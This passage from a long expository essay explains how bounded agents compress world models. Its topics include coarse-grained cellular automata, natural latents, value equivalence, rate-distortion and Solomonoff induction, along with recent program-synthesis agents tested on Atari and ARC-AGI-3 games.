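The agent can also predict in less detail. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if no method can predict its future much faster than running it, and suggested that such systems explain why complex parts of nature are so hard to model. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that people usually want only coarse-grained information, which may be predictable even when the details aren't.

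They group neighbouring cells into blocks and replace each block with a single summary value. If *f* is the original rule, *C* replaces blocks with their summaries, and *g* is a rule for the summaries, they require that

$$C\big(f^{\,N}(x)\big) = g\big(C(x)\big)$$

for every starting row *x*, where *N* is the number of steps of the original rule that correspond to one step of the new one. In other words, running the detailed world and then summarizing it must give the same result as summarizing it first and running the simpler rule. The predictions are then exact, although they leave out detail.

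We can check this by hand for rule 146, under which a cell becomes 1 if the pattern is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Going through the possible patterns shows that three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row at the step before, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. If we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block "full" when all its cells are 1, then after three steps a block is full exactly when it and both its neighbours were full before. This rule for full blocks is very simple, even though rule 146 itself produces irregular patterns.

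Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from rules that quickly settle down to rules with complex, interacting structures. One of these automata, rule 110, can run any program but becomes much simpler and predictable when coarse-grained, according to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008).

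*Prediction* (2010) notes, for example, that the paths of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office become unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure is still easy to predict.

Sometimes the agent can predict how often something happens but not when. Finzi and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, a simple three-equation model of convection. Over the period they chose, a small error in the starting position grows by a factor of about ten trillion. Giving the network the starting position to ten bits did not improve its predictions over giving it no starting position at all. But it learned roughly how often the system visits each region.

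A simple coarse-grained rule may not answer the question the agent cares about. If a row under rule 146 starts with random cells, one block in eight is full. After three steps only one in 512 is, and after six steps only one in 32,768. The simple rule predicts that full blocks will soon almost disappear, but it doesn't describe the rest of the pattern. Coarse-graining also can't make every question about rule 110 easy. Rule 110 can run any program, so some questions about its long-term behaviour have no algorithm that always answers them, whatever summary the agent uses.

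Finding a useful summary can also take a lot of computation. There are 256 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each possible block of three cells, but over four billion for blocks of five. Researchers have therefore looked for better search methods, as in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020).

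## What can an agent leave out when the model is still too big?

Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards detail that people hardly notice and that can't be recovered from the file. Engineers call this lossy compression. A bounded agent can do the same to its model of the world if the model still doesn't fit in memory. Causal states keep everything in the past that helps predict the future, so an agent that needs a smaller model has to accept some worse predictions. Which errors it can tolerate depends on the questions it expects to answer and the decisions it has to make.

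### One variable that explains many

Things with bark usually also have leaves, wood and roots. An agent that tracks ten yes-or-no traits like these needs 1,023 numbers for a full table of their joint distribution. If the traits are independent once the agent knows whether the object is a tree, it can add a variable for that and needs only 21 numbers: one for how common trees are and two for each trait.

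"Tree" is a latent variable, meaning the agent infers it instead of observing it. Wentworth and Lorell, who use this example, expect realistic agents to build their models around latent variables that explain why observations go together. Early twentieth-century biologists did this when they noticed that some species shared a long list of traits and inferred a common ancestor.

The model with 21 numbers leaves out the fact that trees with needles usually have cones, because it treats these traits as independent among trees. The agent can add another latent variable for conifers or accept slightly worse predictions.

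Two agents can also use different latent variables for the same observations. One may explain a long series of die rolls by an unknown bias, while the other stores the correlations between the rolls and has no variable for the bias. Both make the same predictions. So if two agents compress the same world separately, it isn't obvious that either could translate the other's summaries into its own.

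### When must two agents' summaries agree?

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that translation is always possible for latent variables that meet two conditions. A pack of cards illustrates both. Someone removes one card without showing it, then shuffles the rest thoroughly. The two observations are the order of the remaining cards before the shuffle and their order after it.

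The missing card meets the first condition, mediation. Once we know which card is missing, the old order gives us no further information about the new one. It also meets the second condition, redundancy, because we can work out the missing card from either order alone. If Λ is the latent variable and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the observations, the conditions are

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

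where *H* is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, in bits. A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both. An agent needs about 226 bits to store the old order and the missing card, but fewer than six to store the missing card alone. If it only wants to predict the new order, it loses nothing by forgetting the old one.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two orders, and each uses a latent variable that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

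Any information the two orders share must also be in Bob's latent, because otherwise the orders would still be correlated once he knew the latent's value. Both orders reveal the missing card, so Bob's latent must reveal it too. He may be storing far more than he needs, such as the entire old order, but he can still work out which card is missing.

Suppose instead that Alice's latent also records which card was on top before the shuffle. It still satisfies mediation, but Bob could be using the new order as his latent, and nobody can recover the old top card from the new order. So Alice loses her guarantee if her latent contains anything she can't recover from each observation alone. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same information.

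Most interesting cases are approximate. A physicist can accurately estimate the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from any moderately large region of it. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region from those in a distant region. Temperature is therefore close to a natural latent.

The theorem still holds when its conditions are only nearly true, with errors measured in bits. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Knowing the second batch of tosses leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's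 bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that first result.

The two conditions can also conflict, as they do for Carol's coin, and some worlds have no good natural latent. The winning side is nearly redundant, but it doesn't mediate. A calculation with Carol's assumptions shows that each batch carries about 3.9 bits of information about the other, and the winning side accounts for less than one of those bits. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but neither batch reveals it exactly. If Carol rounds the bias, she can infer the rounded value more reliably from each batch, but it explains less of what the batches have in common.

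The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observations. The person who stores correlations between die rolls uses no mediating latent, so the theorem doesn't cover him. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but computing it may take a long time. Wentworth and Lorell expect agents with limited capacity to converge on natural latents because these are the smallest variables that mediate, but they argue for this only informally.

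### Summaries that survive interventions

A summary that predicts well may still mislead an agent that acts. Suppose 900 cars and 100 trucks use a road each day, and the trucks cause all the wear. As long as the mix stays the same, the city can predict the wear perfectly from total traffic, because half as many vehicles cause half as much wear.

If the city closes the road every other day, a detailed model predicts an average of 450 cars and 50 trucks a day, which is 500 vehicles and half the old wear. A simple model that contains only the total gives the same answer if we set the total to 500. But if the city bans trucks, the detailed model predicts 900 vehicles and no wear, while the simple model, with the total set to 900, predicts 90% of the old wear.

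Causal abstraction is the requirement that intervening and summarizing give the same result in either order. Let τ be the rule that turns detailed states into summaries, and let ω turn each detailed intervention *i* into an intervention on the summary. If *P* is the detailed model and *Q* is the simple one, we need

$$P\big(\tau(X) = y \mid do(i)\big) = Q\big(Y = y \mid do(\omega(i))\big)$$

for every summary value *y* and every intervention *i* that the agent might consider. Coarse-grained cellular automata satisfy a similar condition for the passage of time.

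Whether a summary passes this test depends on what the agent can do. The traffic total fails if the city can ban trucks, but if the city can only open and close the road, the total passes and the city can forget the difference between cars and trucks.

### Keeping what changes the value of actions

An agent can discard even accurate predictions if they don't affect what it should do. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this for agents that learn to collect rewards.

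Such an agent often plans by giving each state *s* a value *v*(*s*), which estimates the total reward it can expect from there. A policy π is its rule for choosing actions. The agent improves its estimates by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here *A* is the action the policy chooses, *r* is the immediate reward, *S′* is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same results with either model.

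Suppose a commuter who takes the bus arrives early 30% of the time, on time 50% of the time, and late 20% of the time. Arriving early or on time is worth 10 to her, and arriving late is worth 2. The expected value of taking the bus is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. A simpler model in which she is on time 80% of the time and never early gives the same 8.4, even though its probabilities are wrong. But if her office starts serving breakfast to people who arrive early, which raises the value of arriving early to 15, the true expected value rises to 9.9 while the simpler model still gives 8.4.

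Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of models an agent can use shrinks as it considers more policies and value functions. In a world with 20 states and five actions, a table of the probabilities of moving between states under each action has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free numbers. If a model must give correct results for ten independent value functions under every policy, at most 1,000 remain free. With 20 independent functions, only the true table qualifies.

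They also show that training a model to make the observed events as probable as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model, even when the agent has room for one, because it spreads the model's limited capacity over everything that happens, whether or not it matters. In their experiments on small navigation and control problems, models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models trained for accurate prediction, and the advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

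MuZero, a program that plays chess, Go and arcade games at a superhuman level, may be a much larger example. It learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves. Grimm and colleagues suggest that value equivalence helps explain its success.

### Spending a fixed number of bits

An agent with a strict memory limit may be unable to store even the smallest value-equivalent model. It then has to decide which errors do the least harm.

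Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions every day. The right answer to each depends on a different fact about its world, and each fact was equally likely to be true or false. The first decision pays £512 if the agent gets it right, the second pays £256, and so on down to £1 for the tenth. An agent that knows all ten facts earns £1,023 a day. One that guesses earns half that on average.

If the agent has room for three bits, it can store the first three facts, earning £896 from those and an average of £63.50 from guessing the other seven. The total of £959.50 is 94% of the maximum. An agent that only wanted to predict as many facts as possible would have no reason to prefer the first three. If it stored the last three instead, it would earn an average of only £515.

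Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the smallest average loss that any code can achieve with a given number of bits. In this example, storing the first three facts loses £63.50 a day, but the minimum for three bits is about £47. A code can get closer to that minimum by using fractions of a bit, recording the most valuable facts almost perfectly and some of the others slightly more accurately than guessing would. In general, it can approach the minimum only by encoding many such lists of facts together.

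Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply this theory to an agent that has to learn about its world by acting in it. Let *M* be the true world, which the agent is uncertain about, and let *M̃* be a simplified version. The smallest distortion possible with *R* bits is

$$D(R) = \min_{I(M;\tilde M)\,\le\, R} E\big[d(M, \tilde M)\big]$$

where *I* is the number of bits that the simplified world reveals about the true one. In one version of their method, *d* is the square of the largest error in the value of any action, assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

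Their algorithm repeatedly picks a world that fits the agent's beliefs, simplifies it, and acts as if the simplified world were real. They compare its rewards with those of an agent that knows the best policy from the start. Over *K* rounds of *H* steps each, its expected total loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\Gamma K R} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{D(R)}$$

The first term is the loss from learning *R* bits. Its average per round shrinks as the agent gains experience, falling to a tenth after a hundred times as many rounds. The second term is the loss from simplifying the world, and its average never shrinks. The benefits of a larger memory therefore take longer to appear, but the agent eventually makes better decisions. Γ limits how much the agent must lose to gain information. Arumugam and Van Roy assume that such a limit exists and leave the proof to later work.

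Their motivating example is an agent that plays a huge number of games at once, with a reward of at most 1/*n* from the *n*th game. They suggest that it could learn the first games and ignore the rest, because the later ones contribute little. However, the later rewards can add up. With a million games, the first thousand are worth up to about 7.5 per step in total, and the others up to about 6.9. If the maximum reward halved from each game to the next, the agent could ignore all but the first ten games and lose only about a thousandth of the maximum total.

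The algorithm also doesn't solve the agent's memory problem. The limit of *R* bits applies to what the agent tries to learn, but the algorithm starts from beliefs about the complete world and compresses those. An agent that followed it literally would need enough memory to hold the large model it was trying to avoid. Arumugam and Van Roy acknowledge that how to run the algorithm in large worlds is still an open question.

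### A summary fixed in advance

An agent can avoid storing the large model if its designer chooses beforehand how to summarize the agent's history. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent that keeps a short summary of this kind and learns the value of each action for each possible summary, without ever building a model of the world.

An action's value can differ between two histories that have the same summary. The distortion Δ is the largest such difference across all actions and all sufficiently long planning horizons. Dong and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent loses at most 4Δ per step on average compared with the best possible policy. In some worlds, every policy that uses only the summary loses at least Δ. The agent's learning time depends on the number of summaries and actions and on how long it takes to judge a policy, but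 not on the complexity of the world.

A service station that handles one customer at a time illustrates this. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs the station 50 cents, while slow service costs nothing but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Long waits damage the station's reputation, so the number of new customers depends on the longest of the last twelve waits.

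The agent's summary is a single bit that records whether a customer is present, so it can't represent the station's reputation. But the best policy is always to serve quickly, which earns 50 cents per step, and one bit is enough for that. In simulations, the agent learned to earn more than it could by always serving slowly. Two simpler agents never switched to fast service. One assumed that its choices didn't affect how many customers came. The other considered serving only a few customers quickly, which hardly changes the longest of twelve waits.

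The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so its limit of 4Δ is informative only if Δ is below 0.25. That is a strict requirement, because Δ compares rewards added up over a long period. At the service station, a good reputation is probably worth more than 25 cents in future sales, so the agent may succeed there for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Agents with many long goals

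The commuter and the service station can use crude models because their decisions depend on so little. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can't use a crude model if it is good at enough different long tasks.

The agent sees the complete state of a finite world with fixed rules, in which it can get from any state to any other. People give it goals of up to *n* steps, such as "go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger". A goal can also offer a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ = 0 means it performs optimally.

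Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can see only how the agent behaves can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.5, goals of up to 101 steps and an agent with no avoidable failures, the error is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.1. For a perfect agent, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the limit does.

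Suppose, for example, that we want to know how often a robot's gripper picks up a cup. We tell the robot to try 100 times and let it choose between two goals, succeeding at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If the gripper works half the time, a capable robot should choose the second goal when *r* is 30 and the first when *r* is 70. We can learn roughly how reliable the gripper is by changing *r* and finding where the robot switches. The robot couldn't choose well for every *r* unless its behaviour depended on the gripper's success rate.

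The bound is much less informative about rare events. If *P* is 0.01 and the agent handles 101 steps perfectly, the permitted error is about 0.014, which is larger than *P*. The theorem therefore allows an agent to leave out some rare events unless it must pursue longer goals.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasing amounts of experience from random actions. As the agents learned to achieve goals of greater length *n*, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell in proportion to 1/√*n*. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of the agents, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. This suggests that an agent's typical performance may matter more than its worst failures, at least in small worlds.

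They also prove that an agent needs no such model if it cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Suppose one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 20% of the time. An agent that wants the door open now should press the first, and it should do the same if the probabilities are 51% and 50%. It needs to know which button is better, but not how well either works. Someone who watches such an agent can't narrow down the probability of any particular outcome, even if the agent always chooses correctly.

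### How much depends on the goals?

These results agree that an agent can leave out less when it has to handle more policies, value functions or goals. A value-equivalent model can be crude if the agent uses few policies and value functions, but with enough of them, only the true model is value-equivalent. Richens and colleagues find that an agent that can achieve a large enough set of long goals must also encode accurate probabilities.

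The agent with ten facts shows the same effect. It did well with three bits because a few decisions mattered far more than the others. If all ten paid £100, it would earn £300 from the three facts it stored and £350 on average from guessing the other seven, only 65% of the maximum. If its owner might ask it to get all ten answers right, it would need all ten bits to be sure of succeeding.

The theorem limits how inaccurately a general agent's behaviour can reflect the world, but it doesn't require the agent to store a table of probabilities or encode its knowledge in any other particular way. For example, an agent that stores the rule of the Game of Life can satisfy the theorem's conclusion without storing each transition separately, though it may not have time to plan with the rule. A general agent can therefore use little memory if its world has enough repeated structure. The theorem does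 limit lossy compression, because an agent with many goals can discard fewer details.

The agent's goals also determine how much detail its model needs. Suppose a warehouse robot receives goals only about which shelf each box is on, and the boxes' movements don't depend on their colours. The theorem then applies to a simplified world of boxes and shelves, so the robot has to encode how its actions move boxes but can ignore their colours. The theorem doesn't cover worlds that the agent sees only in part, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would need to learn about their hidden variables.

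Researchers are also trying to have agents find these simplified worlds themselves. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that experiments on its surroundings to discover which hidden factors affect its tasks. The experiments become harder as the agent learns, and its world model keeps a compact description of the factors that matter for control. On simulated control and robotic manipulation tasks, the method reportedly learned from less data and transferred better to new combinations of objects and skills, and to some tasks it had never seen.

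A compact model can transfer to a new task only if it contains the information that task needs. If the warehouse robot has discarded the boxes' colours and its owner then asks for every red box, it can't recover the colours from its summary and has to look at the boxes again. To avoid this, it would have had to keep the colours before it had any use for them.

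## Can an agent learn such a program from experience?

Unless a designer supplies the program, the agent has to find one that fits its experience, and it needs some way to choose among the many programs that do. An ideal method exists, but no computer can carry it out.

### Solomonoff induction

In the early 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed that a learner should consider every program that could have produced its observations and give shorter programs more weight. If each program *p* defines a distribution over observations, the learner's probability for the observations *x* is

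$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-|p|}\, p(x)$$

where |*p*| is the program's length in bits and *p*(*x*) is the probability it gives to *x*. The programs are self-delimiting, so their weights add up to at most one. To predict the next symbol, the learner divides *M* of the longer sequence by *M* of the sequence so far.

Suppose a program for a fair coin takes 10 bits and a program for a coin that always lands heads takes 15. The fair-coin program starts out 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the always-heads program, so the two are equally likely after five heads in a row, and the always-heads program is 32 times as likely after ten.

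This method learns any world whose law is a program. If the true law μ takes *K* bits, it is one of the terms in the sum, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2⁻ᴷμ(*x*). Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{\mu(x)} + K$$

The learner therefore needs at most *K* more bits to describe its observations than someone who knew the law from the start, no matter how many observations it makes. With a law of 1,000 bits and a million observations, that is at most 0.001 extra bits per observation. In a world without randomness, the learner gives the correct next symbol a probability below one half at most 1,000 times, because each time at least halves *M*(*x*), which never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

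The guarantee covers only the observations the learner receives. An agent that chooses its own actions may never try the one that would correct a false belief.

No program can make these predictions. If one could, we could write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the symbol to which the first assigns the lower probability. The second program would be a computable world in which the learner is wrong at every step, but Solomonoff's learner makes only finitely many mistakes in any computable world. A computer can approximate *M* from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't in general compute how close the approximation is.

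### The price of search

A computer can search for a single good program. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method for problems where we can check whether an answer is correct. It runs all programs side by side and gives each one of length *L* bits a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the available time. If a correct program has *L* bits and needs *t* steps, the method finds it within about 2ᴸ × *t* steps.

The factor 2ᴸ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in theory the method is as fast as any other up to a constant. But for a 100-bit program, the constant is about 10³⁰. If that program takes a millisecond to run and check, finding it takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. And 100 bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. (Epiplexity leaves out this cost.)

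An agent that already knows something about the world can search much faster. If it knows that a row of cells follows an elementary cellular automaton, it has only 256 rules to test. If a more suitable language shortens the correct program from 100 bits to 60, the search becomes about a trillion times faster. A language model trained on human code can also help, because it generates the kinds of programs that people write. If one in a thousand of those programs is correct, the agent can expect to test about a thousand before finding one that works.

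### Looking inside the mechanism

Wentworth suggested two changes to Solomonoff's method. The first is to weight causal diagrams by description length, counting only the savings from reused sub-diagrams, so that even the infinite factorial diagram would have positive probability. The second is to let the agent learn from the inside of a mechanism as well as its output.

His example is a program that runs on a server and answers requests over the internet. Solomonoff's learner sees only the answers. An engineer could also open the machine and measure some of its voltages. Unlike the answers alone, these measurements would rule out programs that give the same answers by different steps.

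Such measurements could greatly shorten the search. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of ten 10-bit parts. If the agent can only check whether the final output is right, it may have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If it can observe each part's input and output, it can search for the parts separately, which takes at most 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 trials. This works only if the agent can tell where one part ends and the next begins.

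Reuse also gives the agent more data about each rule. In the Game of Life, a learner must learn what happens to a cell under each of 512 patterns. If it assumes that every cell follows the same rule, a single step of a random 100 × 100 grid gives it 10,000 examples, almost certainly enough to see every pattern. If it allows each cell its own rule, it gets one example per rule per step and would need about 3,500 steps on average to see every pattern at a given cell, even if the grid stayed random.

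Wentworth left open what properties the resulting algorithm would have, whether a computer could run it, and what data would make it practical. He noted that some existing methods for learning causal diagrams work only for very small systems or with very large amounts of data. Others need less data but sometimes require a lot of computation, and these methods generally don't search for repeated parts.

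Whether a computer could run the method probably depends on what the agent can observe. An agent that sees every variable can check a proposed rule against each recorded case in a few steps. If most variables are hidden, the repeated parts could carry out any computation between observations, and the agent would again face programs that might never finish.

### Letting a language model write the program

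Researchers have made more progress by asking language models to propose programs. In 2024, Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced WorldCoder, an agent that records what happens when it acts and has a language model write a Python program to explain the record. One function in the program predicts the next state and another predicts the reward. When a prediction fails, the language model revises the code.

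*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that WorldCoder uses a language model to write a simulator, whereas other agents use the model as the simulator. WorldCoder can then plan by running ordinary code, without calling the language model again. It learned from much less experience than deep reinforcement learning, but only in grid worlds and simple text-based tasks.

Later programs for game playing cover more of the game. *Code World Model* (2026) lists functions that a planner can use for legal actions, observations and the end of the game. In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues gave a language model the written rules and some sample games for ten board and card games, four of them newly invented, and had it write such a program for each. For games with hidden cards, the model also wrote a function that inferred the hidden state from what the player had seen. A search algorithm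 then used the program to choose moves, and it did at least as well in nine of the ten games as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model choosing moves directly. The agent had the written rules, so it didn't have to discover them.

Also in 2025, Lionel Wong and colleagues used language models to write a new, small probabilistic program for each question about a sports contest. The contests were described in a few sentences, some with unusual details. A language model picked out the relevant considerations to include in the program, and a standard inference algorithm calculated the probabilities. The results matched people's judgments better than the language model's direct answers did.

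An agent like this never has to store one program for its whole world, but it must store the language model, which holds the background knowledge. It also needs a way to keep its programs consistent, because programs written for different questions may contradict each other. The researchers compared the answers with human judgments, so their experiment didn't measure how accurate the programs were.

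### Hundreds of small programs

A single program for a complicated world is hard to find, because one faulty line can spoil all its predictions. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task among hundreds of small programs, called experts. One expert might contain the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another the rule that a player who moves left on a platform has a horizontal velocity of −2.

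Each expert gives a probability distribution for the next observation. If its rule applies, it puts most of the probability on one value. For anything its rule doesn't cover, it gives every value the same probability. PoE-World then multiplies the distributions together and rescales the result:

$$P(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the distribution from expert *i*, given everything observed so far, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. PoE-World chooses the weights that make the observed events most probable, and deletes experts with very low weights.

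Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. The expert for moving left gives −2 a probability of 90% and the other two values 5% each. A second expert gives 0 a probability of 90% when the player is touching a wall. Away from walls, it multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, so −2 stays at 90%. When the player moves left into a wall and the experts have equal weights, −2 and 0 each get about 49%. If the wall expert has a weight of 2 because it has been right more often in such cases, the probability of 0 rises to about 94%.

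The method therefore works well with partial knowledge. An agent that has learned how walls work but not how skulls work can add an expert for walls and leave everything about skulls uncertain. When it learns about skulls, it can add another expert without rewriting the first. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also let each expert read the whole history, because with a shared hidden state they would have to revise every expert whenever they added something to that state.

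PoE-World was tested on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, after a demonstration of less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
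| PPO, a standard learning algorithm, after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

PoE-World earned its 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge by collecting a key, which never happens in the demonstration. It also collected the key in a rearranged version of the game with more enemies and ladders, for which it had no demonstration. But it still lost heavily at Pong, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps.

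PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge has over 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100 and wrongly lets the player fly around the map. The longer program was better here, but it isn't the short set of rules behind the game, which originally fitted on an eight-kilobyte cartridge. On random frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It also relied on other software to identify the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to adapt that software by hand for both games.

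### Learning unfamiliar games

The strongest results in 2026 come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. Each public game has six to ten levels on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. *Memento 3* (2026) gives the efficiency score for a completed level as (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15, where *h* is the number of actions a person needs and *a* is the number the agent needs. An agent that uses twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25.

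In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a coding agent wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against everything seen so far, and then planned with it. A controller repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases with simpler general rules, as a practical substitute for minimizing description length. With GPT-5.5, the system completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%.

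*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) focuses on choosing informative experiments. Its agent counts the outcomes of each action on each type of object. The game has no randomness, so if clicking a blue square has changed its colour six times and done nothing three times, the agent's model must be missing some difference between the two cases. The agent then looks for that difference. Without these counts, the score fell from 78% to 58%, mainly because the agent never discovered some of the rules it needed. The agent also keeps notes in ordinary language on ideas too vague to program, and these notes reduced the number of actions it needed early in a game.

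*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model decide when to experiment, when to rewrite its program and how to search for a plan. Software around the model replays the full history through each new version of the program and reports every wrong prediction. It also compares each action's result with the program's prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. With Claude Fable 5, the agent completed every public game, using 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline.

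| System | Language model | Score on public games | Comparison, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 1.5%, model alone |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 45.4%, ordinary coding agent |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 62.3%, ordinary coding agent |
| Zeng and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 99.2% | 58.7%, ordinary coding agent |

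These gains might come from writing the world as a program or from the rest of the system. To test this, Zeng and colleagues replaced the program with prose on the ten hardest games, using Claude Opus 4.8, and the score fell from 73% to 59%. In one level, the agent with a program listed the possible arrangements of the pieces and finished in 279 actions, while the agent with prose needed 1,219.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, reached a different result with stronger models. He compared agents required to keep only a written description of the game with agents also required to maintain a program. With GPT-5.5 at its higher effort setting, agents with only the description scored 72.5%, and those that also maintained a program scored 69.7%. Asking the agents to simplify the program raised the latter score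 to 73.1%, and exact checks against the record raised it to 74.8%. Simplification improved scores in three of the four combinations of model and effort tested, and lowered them in the weakest.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Rodionov's agents with written descriptions completed every level and scored 96.0%. Those with programs and checks scored 98.8%, but their token cost was more than three times as high by Rodionov's measure. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, an ordinary coding agent with the same language model scored 62.3%, although it could also keep notes and run code. Much of the advantage of Zeng and colleagues' system may therefore come from how it organizes the work. Rodionov's experiment doesn't show that code is unnecessary, because the agents with written descriptions could still write short programs at any time.

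All these scores are from the public games. Rodionov warns that some of the language models came out after the games did and may have been trained on solutions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the benchmark's official competition track, which uses undisclosed games and requires the agent to run on a single graphics processor within nine hours, without internet access. The score for the public games doesn't account for computing time or memory, so an agent can do well without tight limits on either.

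### A program can fit the record and still fail

Replaying the record can't reveal a rule that never came up. Suppose a rule matters in one position out of 1,000. A random sample of 500 positions will miss it about 61% of the time, and a program without the rule will then pass every check. A planner can make this worse, because it searches for positions where the program predicts success, including ones where that prediction is wrong.

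*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) gives an extreme, hand-built example. A faulty function for inferring hidden states passes all 8,156 checks, but an agent that plans with it loses every game, compared with a fair baseline of a 50% win rate. The paper recommends testing a program on the positions that the planner reaches, or by playing games with it.

Checking each prediction during play catches some of these errors. When Zeng and colleagues removed this check, the score on the ten hardest games fell from 73% to 52%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. In one level, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations that worked only once. It continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction and ran out of energy.

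Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to how useful a program is. Piriyakulkij and colleagues added rules to PoE-World that exclude physically impossible scenes. Its prediction accuracy in Montezuma's Revenge barely changed, but the number of successful plans rose from two to five out of nine attempts.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Neural networks can learn to predict without anyone writing a program, but researchers disagree about what the networks learn. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensifying debate over whether large generative models simulate the world or only produce plausible output. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that Diamond, a neural network that generates video-game frames, sometimes let players walk through walls even after training on almost 100 hours of play.

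In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always suggested legal turns. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Networks trained only on efficient routes also often failed when the researchers forced detours.

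In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas they found did not resemble this law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

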